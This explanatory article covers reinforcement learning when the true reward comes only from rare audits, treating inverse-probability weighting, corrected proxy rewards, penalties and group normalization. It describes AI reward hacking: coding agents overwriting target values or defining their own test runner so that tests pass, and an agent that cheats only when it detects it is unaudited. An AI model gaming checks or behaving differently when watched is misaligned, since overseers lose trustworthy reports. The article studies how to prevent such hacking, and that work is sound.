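# Reinforcement learning when the true reward is observed on only a fraction of episodes

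## The setting: episodes with and without the true reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward. This method needs a score for every attempt, but the score that the trainers care about is often too expensive to obtain each time. For example, a coding agent might learn to fix bugs in software projects. Automatic tests score every attempt within seconds, and on one attempt in a hundred, an experienced engineer also reviews the change in full and decides whether the project should accept it. The engineer's verdict is the *true reward*, the score that the trainers care about. The test result is a *cheap reward*, which is available for every attempt but can disagree with the verdict. To *audit* an attempt means to run the expensive evaluation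 that gives its true reward, and the *audit rate* $p$ is the probability that a given attempt is audited, here 0.01.

Tests and reviewers often disagree. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with an automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Review is noisy too, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR reports its scores relative to that figure. Some of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, so a rejection doesn't imply that the AI gamed the tests.

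Trickery is the case that matters most for training, though. An *exploit* is behaviour that earns a high cheap reward and a low true reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, describe two from coding environments: a model overwrites the target value in its own solution file so that the supplied test passes, or it defines its own test-running function, which the grader then executes. The *exploit share* $q$ is the fraction of the agent's current episodes that contain the exploit. (Some papers count only the episodes that pass the cheap check. If half of all attempts pass and a tenth of those are exploits, $q$ is 0.05 on the definition used here and 0.1 on theirs.)

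### From a score to an update

One complete attempt is an *episode*. For a language model it consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, although the response may contain hundreds of separate actions, such as opening files and running commands. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$. Write $R(x,y)$ for the true reward. Training with full information would maximise its average over prompts and over the agent's own responses,

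$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],$$

by taking repeated small steps uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Nobody can sum over every possible response to find that slope. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ gets round the difficulty, because it turns the slope into an average over responses that the agent actually produces:

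$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the product of a direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely and a number for how good the response was. In a long episode, the log-probability is a sum over the individual actions, so the simplest version multiplies each action's gradient by the same number, whether the action was a decisive command or an irrelevant one.

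Raw rewards make for noisy steps. The standard remedy subtracts a *baseline* $b(x)$, usually an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, and what remains is the *advantage*:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x).$$

If the engineer would accept 60% of the agent's fixes for some bug, an accepted fix has an advantage of +0.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Subtracting the baseline $b(x)$ does not change the average step, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of the agent's responses sum to one, so the term $b(x)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over those responses.

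Much current language-model training gets its baseline by comparison. *Group-relative training*, or GRPO, samples a group of $K$ responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese laboratory that uses the method, gives the practical appeal: it does away with a second network, typically as large as the agent itself, that would otherwise have to estimate the baseline. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, group mean $\bar r$ and group standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

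$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some versions drop the denominator and use $r_i - \bar r$ alone, because the division inflates the advantages on prompts where almost every response succeeds or almost every one fails.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two of eight responses pass the tests (reward 1), six fail (reward 0), and one of the two passes is an exploit. With division by the group's standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of +1.62 and each failure −0.54, so training on tests alone reinforces the exploit as strongly as the honest fix. If an engineer then audits the exploit and its reward drops to 0, the honest fix is the only success and its advantage rises to +2.47. The exploit and the six failures now each have an advantage of −0.35, so the audit changes the update for all eight responses.

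When every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) counts this among the method's main flaws. Rare audits make the problem far worse when training uses only true rewards, because a comparison needs at least two audited responses to the same prompt. If each response is audited independently with a probability of 1%, about one in 370 groups of eight has at least two audited responses.

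### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the problem its usual formulation in a May 2016 essay, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward only in some episodes, called labelled episodes, but the aim is still a policy that earns a high reward on every episode, labelled or not. Christiano distinguished two versions of the problem. With random labels, each episode has a fixed chance of being labelled. With requested labels, also called active learning, the agent can ask for the reward on the episodes it would learn most from.

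Performance then depends on how many episodes and how many labels a method needs, and a method can do well on one and terribly on the other. Christiano's example of a combined measure is $N + 1000F$, for $N$ episodes and $F$ labels, which counts one label as much as a thousand episodes. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary reinforcement learning masters a task in 20,000 labelled episodes, for a total of about 20 million. An agent that sees labels on 1% of episodes and discards the rest still needs 20,000 labels, so it must run two million episodes, and the total rises to 22 million. An agent that learned as fast as if it saw every reward would need only 20,000 episodes and 200 labels, for a total of 220,000. Labelling a smaller fraction of episodes therefore lowers the total only if the agent also learns from the unlabelled ones.

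Christiano wanted such methods partly to reduce how often the true reward must be measured, but mainly so that the agent would treat signals such as test results as evidence about what is good rather than as its definition. An agent whose goal is to pass the tests can succeed by fooling them, but if its goal is the engineer's approval and it uses the tests only to predict the engineer's verdict, fooling them gains it nothing and makes them less informative. This argument describes an ideal learner. An algorithm that puts the test result into the policy gradient whenever the verdict is missing still treats the tests as the definition of what is good on those episodes, even if its designers intended otherwise.

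*Human in counterfactual loop*, a post by Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a system that consults a human at random, with a very small fixed probability, before each action and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have said. A companion post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, presents this rule as labelling a random subset of the data while the system is in use. Because the labelled episodes are chosen at random, they are a fair sample of what the agent does now, so even a few labels are informative about all the other episodes. Labels collected beforehand describe situations the agent may no longer face and behaviour it may no longer show.

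*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) brought the idea to a wider audience about a month later. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They distinguished cases in which the designer writes down the wrong objective from cases in which the designer knows the right one, or can at least evaluate it, but lacks the resources to do so often. They called the second kind *scalable oversight*, and their main framework for it was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In their example, an office-cleaning robot's true objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result, and the substitute that can be checked often is whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns only from visible dirt has a reason to sweep the mess under the rug. They argued that a robot whose reward is the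 rare detailed inspection would avoid hiding the mess, because doing so only breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. They proposed a very modest first experiment, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart and sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, and they expected it to succeed because the reward is so simple.

### What to do with an unaudited episode

When the true reward is observed on only one episode in a hundred, the training algorithm has to do something with the other ninety-nine. The most cautious option is to ignore them and apply an ordinary algorithm to the audited episodes, where the true reward is known. Amodei and colleagues took this as the baseline that any better method should beat, and expected it to learn very slowly. Its advantage is that the updates don't use the proxy reward, so training can't reinforce behavior that exploits the proxy's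 flaws. If every episode is equally likely to be audited, the average update also points towards higher true reward.

Using the test reward on unaudited episodes and the true reward on audited ones keeps all the data but also nearly all of the incentive to cheat. Suppose an honest fix scores 1 from both the tests and the engineer, a failed attempt scores 0 from both, and an exploit scores 1 from the tests and 0 from the engineer. At an audit rate of 1%, the exploit earns on average $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$, so training reinforces it almost as much as an honest fix. For the exploit to do no better on average than a failed attempt, a caught exploit would have to score −99. Inverse-probability weighting (dividing an observed quantity by its probability of being observed) assigns it the same score. The lower the audit rate, the larger this penalty must be.

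Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that trainers cannot in general replace audits by looking for signs of cheating in the proxy rewards. They consider an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and a monitor that sees the whole training record: prompts, responses, the checker's decisions, and even the agent's parameters and gradients. The checker's decisions do not depend on which accepted responses are correct, so the record has the same probability distribution whether some of them are exploits or none are. The monitor therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases. An audit can distinguish the cases because it reveals whether a particular accepted response is correct. The theorem is a worst-case result that treats every assignment of correctness the checker permits as possible. An engineer who already knows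 what honest code looks like does better, but only by using knowledge from outside the record.

The remaining option is to fit a model to the audited episodes and use it to predict the true reward on the others. Christiano's Arbital post *Reward engineering* proposes this as the simple approach when the trainers have direct access to the objective but cannot evaluate it often. In the best-known early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment. A prediction has an advantage over the test results alone because it can also draw on much else in the episode. But it is still a proxy for the true reward, and it can differ from the engineer's judgement, most easily on behaviour unlike anything in the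 audited sample, such as a newly discovered exploit.

### A hidden reward is different from a sparse one

Unobserved rewards resemble sparse rewards, an older and better-known difficulty in reinforcement learning. In a *sparse-reward* task, such as a maze with a reward only at the exit, the agent always sees its reward, but the reward is almost always zero. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) distinguishes the two problems. A zero is an observation, from which the agent learns that what it just did earned nothing. In the paper's framework, the monitored Markov decision process, an unobserved reward is marked ⊥, which has no numerical value, but the hidden reward still counts towards the total that the agent should maximise. The agent therefore can't tell from ⊥ whether an episode that nobody reviewed was excellent or fraudulent.

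The distinction between hidden and sparse rewards matters in practice. If every episode has the same chance $p$ of being audited, recording missing rewards as 0 does little to change the direction of the plain policy gradient, because it only multiplies the average step by $p$. If engineers audit some kinds of response more often than others, recording zeros penalizes the kinds they audit less. Methods built for sparse rewards can fail outright when rewards are hidden. Many of them rely on optimism: the agent assumes that untried actions are valuable, tries them, and lowers its estimate if the reward is less than expected. If the reward stays hidden, the agent gets no evidence that its estimate is too high and doesn't correct it. A true reward can also be both hidden and sparse. If an engineer audits 1% of episodes, and 1% of those contain an exploit, the engineer sees one exploit per ten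 thousand episodes on average.

### Four questions for the evidence

Whether such training works depends first on *bias*, meaning whether the average update still points towards the true reward when most episodes carry a substitute or nothing. It also depends on *variance*, because an update can be right on average but too noisy to be useful in any single step. Li and colleagues train on 256 responses per step. Auditing 1% of these would cover two or three, but they audit about 30% of the responses that pass an initial check.

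Another problem is *credit assignment*. An engineer who rejects a fix gives one number, perhaps a very large negative one, for an episode of several hundred actions, and training has to attribute it to the few actions that made up the exploit. The last problem is *timing*. At a 1% audit rate, an exploit occurs a hundred times on average, up to and including its first audit, and the tests reward it in most of those episodes. Whether the audits catch the exploit before it spreads through the agent's behaviour depends on how fast those rewards reinforce it.

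## Weighting audited rewards so that the estimate stays unbiased

Training can aim at the true reward even when most episodes are unaudited, provided that each audited episode also counts for similar unaudited ones. At an audit rate of 1%, each audited episode gets a weight of 100. Survey statisticians do the same when some households are more likely than others to be sampled, dividing each household's answer by its probability of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the general result for unequal probabilities in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, and this form of inverse-probability weighting is named after them.

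### Audited rewards alone

Take a finished episode with true reward $r$. Let $m$ be 1 if the trainers audit it and 0 if they don't, and let $p$ be the probability that they do. The simplest weighted estimate of the true reward is

$$\hat r_{\text{audited}} = \frac{m\,r}{p}.$$

With probability $p$ this equals $r/p$, and otherwise it equals 0, so its mean over the audit draw is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_{\text{audited}}] = p\cdot\frac{r}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = r.$$

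An estimate is *unbiased* if its mean equals the quantity it estimates, even if individual values are far off. At a 1% audit rate, a bug fix that the engineer would accept scores 100 if she reviews it and 0 if she doesn't. The average of these two scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 1, which is the true reward.

The result carries over from rewards to updates because the policy gradient multiplies each reward by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which does not depend on the audit draw. Averaging first over the draw and then over responses gives

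$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

the same average step that an audit of every episode would produce. A group's mean can still serve as the baseline. Strictly, that mean includes the response's own reward, but Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, show that the overlap only multiplies the average gradient by $(K-1)/K$ for a group of $K$ responses. In a group of eight, the step is an eighth shorter and points the same way.

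Weighting also removes the need for two audited responses in the same group, since every response now has an estimated reward, even if that estimate is 0. Nomand and colleagues face a harder problem because, to save computation, they generate only the opening of each response and complete a random subset. They can compare two responses only if both are complete, so they must divide by the probability of completing both, which would be one in ten thousand if each response were completed independently with probability 1%. With audits, every response is complete and only rewards are missing, so dividing by $p$ is enough.

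### Correcting the cheap reward

Using audited rewards alone throws away the test results. The alternative starts from the cheap reward $c$ and uses audits to correct it:

$$\hat r_{\text{corrected}} = c + \frac{m}{p}(r - c).$$

Since $m$ has mean $p$, the mean of this estimate is $c + (r - c) = r$. This holds even if $c$ is inaccurate or unrelated to $r$. The table shows what each kind of response scores at a 1% audit rate.

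| Response | Cheap reward $c$ | True reward $r$ | Audited rewards alone: unaudited / audited | Corrected cheap reward: unaudited / audited | Mean of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 1 | 1 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −99 | 0 |

With the correction, honest fixes score 1 whether or not anyone audits them, so the audit draw adds noise only to the scores of exploits. How often the two rewards disagree determines which estimate is less noisy overall.

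*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces the corrected form to Cassel and colleagues in 1976 and applies it to problems such as online advertising, where a company learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but not whether they would have clicked on the others. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) replaces $c$ with a machine-learning model's prediction and lets the probability of collecting a true label vary from case to case. The estimate stays unbiased however poor the predictions are, because the true labels correct their errors on average. A model that predicts the engineer's verdict can therefore estimate the reward on unaudited episodes without becoming the training target.

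Trainers can also give the proxy reward only partial weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a paper on evaluation, describes an estimator that multiplies the proxy score by a weight $\lambda$ both where the estimator adds it and where the correction subtracts it. For a single episode, the analogous estimate is $\lambda c + (m/p)(r - \lambda c)$, where $c$ is the proxy reward, $r$ is the true reward, $p$ is the probability of an audit, and $m$ is 1 if the episode is audited and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $r$ for any fixed $\lambda$, so the choice of $\lambda$ affects only the noise. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the estimate from audited rewards alone, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction.

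If the tests accept every correct response, $r - c$ is −1 for an exploit and 0 for everything else, so the correction adds a push against audited exploits to ordinary training on the tests. Moya and colleagues use this form of correction. They estimate how the probability of exploits changes with the agent's parameters by dividing each audited exploit's contribution by its probability of being selected for audit, while audited correct responses contribute zero. Subtracting this estimate once from the test-reward gradient would give the true-reward gradient on average. Their method instead multiplies the estimate by a strength that the trainers choose, and removes the part that would slow the rise in the pass rate. It can therefore push against exploits harder than the true reward alone would.

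### What can break the average

The proofs divide by the audit probability, so the trainers have to know it. If they record $\hat p$ when the real probability is $p$, the mean of the corrected estimate becomes

$$c + \frac{p}{\hat p}(r-c), \qquad\text{which is off by}\qquad \left(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)(c-r).$$

Dudík and colleagues show that the estimate's bias is the product of the error in the audit probability and the error in the proxy reward. They call the estimator "doubly robust" because the bias vanishes if either one is right. Suppose the engineers are meant to review 2% of changes but review only 1%. The estimate still averages 1 for a genuine fix, but it averages 0.5 instead of 0 for an exploit. The same shortfall does less harm to the estimate that uses audited rewards alone, because it halves every reward on average, which shortens the steps but leaves their direction unchanged.

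Trainers sometimes introduce such an error on purpose by capping large weights to limit noise. With a cap of 20 at a 1% audit rate, an exploit averages $1 - 0.01 \times 20 = 0.8$, which is most of its test reward. Nomand and colleagues list capping weights and dividing by the total observed weight as departures from their exact result. They note that either can reduce the overall error if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

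The audit probability can differ between episodes. Engineers might review 5% of the changes that touch test files and 0.5% of the rest, as long as they divide each correction by its own audit probability. The probability can be zero where $c$ and $r$ are certain to agree. For example, engineers can skip all changes that fail the tests if they would never accept one. But if a faulty test rejects a good fix and failing changes are never audited, the fix keeps its score of 0. Likewise, an exploit in a kind of file that reviewers never open keeps its score of 1. Larger weights on other audits can't correct either error. The estimate from audited rewards alone requires a positive probability wherever the true reward might differ from zero, even if $c$ is always correct there.

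When $c$ is a learned prediction, trainers must fit it on different episodes from the ones they use to correct it. A flexible model fitted to the audited episodes can match their true rewards exactly. If the trainers then compute corrections on those same episodes, every $r - c$ is zero, and the prediction errors on unaudited episodes go uncorrected. Dudík and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that the predictions come from separate data.

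The agent's behaviour must not depend on the audit draw either. If an agent can tell which episodes the engineers will review, and it writes honest fixes in those and cheats in the other 99%, both estimates average 1, although the true average is 0.01. Drawing the audits at random after the episode has ended prevents this, since the agent has nothing to detect. Reviewers can also make the chance of an audit depend on the outcome. If they abandon half of their reviews of exploits because the code is hard to follow, the real audit probability for an exploit is half the recorded one, and exploits again average 0.5. Nomand and colleagues guard against such effects by drawing with fresh randomness and logging the probabilities before anyone sees the outcomes.

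Weighting recovers, on average, whatever the auditors would have reported on every episode, including their mistakes. Suppose they accept a share $\phi$ of bad fixes and reject a share $\psi$ of good ones. The average verdict on a response with true reward $r$ (0 or 1) is then

$$\phi + (1-\phi-\psi)\,r.$$

If those shares are the same for every kind of response and add up to less than one, the direction of training doesn't change, because the baseline absorbs the constant and the factor in front of $r$ only shortens the step. Random inconsistency of the kind METR found among maintainers therefore mainly adds noise. Errors that depend on the agent's behaviour are worse, because an exploit that fools the engineer every time is recorded with a true reward of 1, even if every episode is audited. Li and colleagues assume that their expensive check is reliable and its errors are independent of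 the agent, and they warn that training would push the agent towards any blind spots in the check.

Finally, the trainer has to use the reward linearly. If the trainer clips all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the −99 for a caught exploit becomes −1, and the exploit's average reward rises from 0 to 0.98. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers are also nonlinear, but they act later, on the gradient as a whole. The nonlinear step that has received the most attention in work on audits is the division in group-relative training.

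### A fixed penalty instead of a weight

Many people's first idea is simpler than weighting: leave the test reward in place and impose a large penalty on every exploit the engineers catch. Let $g$ be what an exploit gains over the agent's alternative when nobody catches it, and $L$ what it loses relative to that alternative when somebody does. The exploit is unprofitable on average if

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,L < 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L > \frac{1-p}{p}\,g.$$

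The penalty must exceed $9g$ at an audit rate of 10%, $99g$ at 1% and $999g$ at 0.1%.

The penalty needed to deter an exploit depends on how often the agent can succeed honestly. At a 1% audit rate, a score of −99 for a caught exploit is the break-even point only on a bug where honest attempts always fail. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, the exploit must beat an average of 0.6 instead of 0, and any score below −39 makes it a losing choice. A penalty tuned on tasks the agent can do may therefore be too small on tasks it can't, where an exploit gains the most over an honest attempt.

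Li and colleagues use a much milder penalty. A caught exploit scores as far below an ordinary failure as an uncaught one scores above it, so $L = g$. By the formula above, exploits then average less than an ordinary failure only if more than half of them are caught. In one of their coding environments, a pass on the initial check scores 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught exploit −2.5, and the budget covers audits of 33% of passes. If every pass were equally likely to be audited, an exploit would average $0.67 \times 3.5 - 0.33 \times 2.5 = 1.52$, three times the reward of a failure. Their preferred method addresses this by first auditing the groups in which few responses pass, where an uncaught exploit would be reinforced most strongly.

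When auditors make mistakes, a penalty that is far too large also discourages honest fixes. Suppose auditors check 1% of episodes, wrongly reject 10% of the honest fixes they see, and give those fixes the same penalty as exploits. With a penalty of 99, an honest fix earns 0.9 on average, the same as if those engineers audited every episode. With a penalty of 990, the average falls to 0.009, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer an honest fix to a failed attempt.

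### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group-relative training often divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which undermines the weighting. In any group of two with unequal rewards, the division gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +0.71 and the other −0.71, however large the gap between them. If one response is an exploit and the other a failed attempt, then at a 1% audit rate the exploit scores higher in 99% of cases and lower in 1%. Its score of −99 in that 1% counts no more than −1 would, so its expected advantage is about +0.69. A full audit would have given both responses a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0.

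In larger groups the division limits the penalty in the same way. Li and colleagues prove, in their Proposition 3, that as one response's reward falls without limit while the others stay within a fixed range, its normalized advantage approaches

$$-\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}, \qquad\text{and every other advantage approaches}\qquad +\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

The limits depend only on the size of the group, and for a group of eight they are −2.47 and +0.35. Worse, the other responses gain from the penalty, including any exploits that the audit missed.

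Their worked example uses a group of eight with four exploits and four failures, at an audit rate of 0.28. An exploit scores 1.2 on the cheap check and a failure 0.2. The true verdict would put all eight at 0.2 and leave nothing to learn from, so the example aims at the stiffer penalty of −0.8 for a caught exploit. Weighting is unbiased for that target too, if a caught exploit receives

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} \approx -5.94.$$

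Suppose the audits catch one of the four exploits. After normalization, the caught exploit has an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught exploits have +0.59 each, and the honest failures have +0.17 each, so the update reinforces the uncaught exploits more than the honest failures.

Li and colleagues measure an update's net effect on cheating by adding up the advantages of all the exploits and dividing by the group size. This *advantage mass* is positive when the update makes exploits more likely and negative when it makes them less likely. Working through every possible number of catches gives the following values.

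| Exploits caught | Probability | Mass with division by the standard deviation | Mass without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.468 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.083 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.536 |
| **Average with weighting** | | **+0.016** | **−0.250** |
| Full audit | | −0.468 | −0.250 |
| No audit | | +0.468 | +0.250 |

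Without the division, each additional catch lowers the mass by the same 0.446, and the average is exactly the full-audit value. With the division, a single catch produces most of the possible reduction, and further catches add too little to offset the cases in which the audits catch nothing. The average is then +0.016, so the update very slightly favours exploits when it should strongly discourage them.

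At lower audit rates the result is close to no audit at all. Proposition 7 of the same paper covers independent audits of single responses and bounds the difference that they can make, for a group with $h$ exploits, by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{h(K-h)(K-1)}{K^3}}\,\left(1-(1-p)^h\right).$$

The bound holds whatever reward a caught exploit receives. For the group above at a 1% audit rate, the bound is 0.037, so the expected mass stays above +0.43 even if the penalty is a million.

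Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, reaches a similar conclusion from a problem unrelated to audits. In Gupta's model, one action always earns a reward of 0.9, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has the lower average reward, so training should make it rarer. But it usually earns more than the safe action, and in groups of eight the normalized update makes it more common. If the rewards are independent, groups of 32 are large enough to correct the direction. If all the risky actions in a group share a single draw, as happens when a system reuses one stored result, the update is in the wrong direction at every group size. Its direction then depends on how often the risky action earns more or less than the safe one, not on how much more or less. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by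 the standard deviation gives the right expected direction in every case.

Auditing a whole group at once closely resembles Gupta's shared draw. Suppose that trainers audit the group of four exploits and four failures together, with probability 0.28. All four exploits then score above the failures 72% of the time and below them 28% of the time, so the expected mass is $(0.72-0.28)\times 0.468 = +0.206$. Li and colleagues report the same figure for their penalty of −0.8. A larger penalty would not change it, because the normalized advantages of a group with only two distinct rewards don't depend on how far apart those rewards are.

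The division is much less harmful when every reward is pass or fail, because it then changes the length of a prompt's average update but not its direction. A theorem in *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, relies on binary rewards for this reason, and a counterexample with three actions shows that the direction can change when rewards take more than two values. Audited rewards used alone take only two values if the engineer's verdict is pass or fail and every response has the same audit rate. At a 1% rate, for example, each response scores 0 or 100. If the audits are also independent, the division preserves the average direction for a prompt. This may not hold for the corrected proxy reward, because a response can score 1, 0 or −99.

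### Correcting a whole group's advantages

The simplest remedy is to drop the division and use $\hat r_i - \bar{\hat r}$ as the advantage. Li and colleagues prove that the expected gradient then depends only on each exploit's audit probability multiplied by the change in reward if it is caught. Auditing responses independently therefore gives the same average update as auditing whole groups, provided the probabilities and rewards are the same.

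Trainers who want to keep the division can apply the weight after it. Li and colleagues credit this method to an October 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*, and prove in their Proposition 8 that it is unbiased. The trainers choose each group with a known probability $p_g$ and, if they choose it, audit every response in it that passed the cheap check. They compute the group's normalized advantages twice, once from the cheap rewards and once from the audited ones, and combine them:

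$$\hat A_i = A_i^{\text{cheap}} + \frac{m_g}{p_g}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{cheap}}\right),$$

where $m_g$ is 1 if they audited the group and 0 otherwise. This is the corrected estimate from earlier with advantages in place of rewards, and the proof is the same: $m_g/p_g$ has mean 1, so the mean of $\hat A_i$ is $A_i^{\text{full}}$. The standard deviation causes no trouble because both sets of advantages are fixed numbers before the draw, and the random weight enters only afterwards.

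In the group of four exploits and four failures, each exploit has an advantage of +0.94 under the proxy rewards and −0.94 after a full audit with the penalty of −0.8. At $p_g = 0.28$, the formula gives each exploit an advantage of +0.94 when the trainers skip the group and about −5.75 when they audit it. The expected mass is −0.468, the same as under a full audit. The trainers audit 1.12 responses in this group on average, the same number as with independent audits.

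An advantage of −5.75 is far below −2.47, the lowest value a normalized advantage can take in a group of eight, so the training software must not normalize a second time. Li and colleagues therefore switch off the software's division. Its subtraction of the group mean can stay on because the corrected advantages already sum to zero.

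## How noisy the gradient becomes at low audit rates

Weighting keeps the estimate correct on average, but at an audit rate of 1% each audited episode has a weight of 100, so each step depends heavily on which episodes the engineers happened to draw. *Variance* measures this dependence as the average squared distance between an estimate and its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the reward.

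### The variance of the two estimates

With audited rewards alone, the estimate is $r/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average square is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/p$. Subtracting the square of its mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_{\text{audited}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{p} - (\mathbb{E}[r])^2.$$

The corrected cheap reward has two sources of randomness. Episodes differ in their true reward, and this part, $\mathrm{Var}(r)$, would remain under a full audit. The audit draw adds the rest. For a given episode, the only random part of $c + (m/p)(r-c)$ is $m/p$, which has variance $1/p - 1$, so

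$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_{\text{corrected}}) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \left(\frac1p - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\left[(r-c)^2\right].$$

Zrnic and Candès derive the same formula, divided by $n$, for an average over $n$ cases. Setting $c = 0$ gives the formula for audited rewards alone, so the correction reduces noise exactly when $\mathbb{E}[(r-c)^2]$ is smaller than $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$. If both rewards are 0 or 1, this condition holds when the fraction of episodes on which the tests and the engineer disagree is smaller than the fraction the engineer accepts.

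The table assumes an engineer who would accept half of all episodes.

| Audit rate | Audited rewards alone | Corrected, 10% of episodes in disagreement | Corrected, 0.1% in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4.75 | 1.15 | 0.259 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 10.15 | 0.349 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 100.15 | 1.249 |

Averaging over $N$ independent episodes divides the variance by $N$, so the table also gives the relative number of episodes needed for equal precision. At a 1% audit rate, an estimate that uses only audited rewards needs 199 times as many episodes as a full audit, and therefore about twice as many audits. If the proxy reward is wrong once in a thousand episodes, the corrected estimate needs only 1.4 times as many episodes as a full audit and about 1.4% as many audits.

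### From reward noise to gradient noise

The policy gradient multiplies each reward by $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, known as the *score function*. Adding up the variances of all the gradient's coordinates, the audit draw contributes

$$\frac1N\left(\frac1p - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\left[(r-c)^2\,\lVert s\rVert^2\right]$$

on top of the variance that a full audit of $N$ episodes would leave. A disagreement therefore adds more noise if it falls on a response with a long score vector.

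Rare responses often have large score vectors (gradients of their log-probability). For a toy agent whose only parameter is the log-odds of using an exploit, the score is $1-q$ for an exploit and $-q$ for any other episode, where $q$ is the exploit share. At $q = 0.001$, an exploit's score is 999 times as large in magnitude as any other episode's, so nearly all the information about whether to exploit, and nearly all the audit noise, comes from the exploits.

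Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a related bound for agents that see a noisy reward at every step. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, it leaves the average gradient unchanged and adds at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to its variance. Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $W^2$ the average of the largest squared score length in an episode, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below one that gives later rewards less weight. The bound shrinks as $1/K$, and so does audit noise. But their theorem assumes noise of the same size whatever the agent does, whereas audit noise is zero wherever the two rewards agree and very large on exploits. One average noise level for all episodes can therefore badly understate the noise in the direction that matters.

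Timor and colleagues also ask whether to spend a fixed budget on a few careful reward labels or many rough ones. In their analysis, the best choice minimises the product of a label's cost and its noise variance. If doubling the time per review cuts the noise variance by more than half, engineers should review fewer changes more thoroughly. Otherwise, they should review more changes quickly. This advice holds only for errors that average to zero. A hurried engineer is more likely to miss a well-hidden exploit, which is a systematic error, and Timor and colleagues prove that extra episodes do not remove systematic error from the gradient.

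### Subtracting the baseline before weighting

When training uses only audited rewards, much of the noise comes from weighting the reward and subtracting the baseline in the wrong order, which is avoidable. Suppose the engineer would accept half of all episodes, so the baseline is 0.5, and the audit rate is 1%. Trainers can weight the reward first and then subtract the baseline, which gives $mr/p - b$, or subtract first and then weight, which gives $m(r-b)/p$. Both give the correct gradient on average.

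| Order | Accepted in an audit | Rejected in an audit | Unaudited | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
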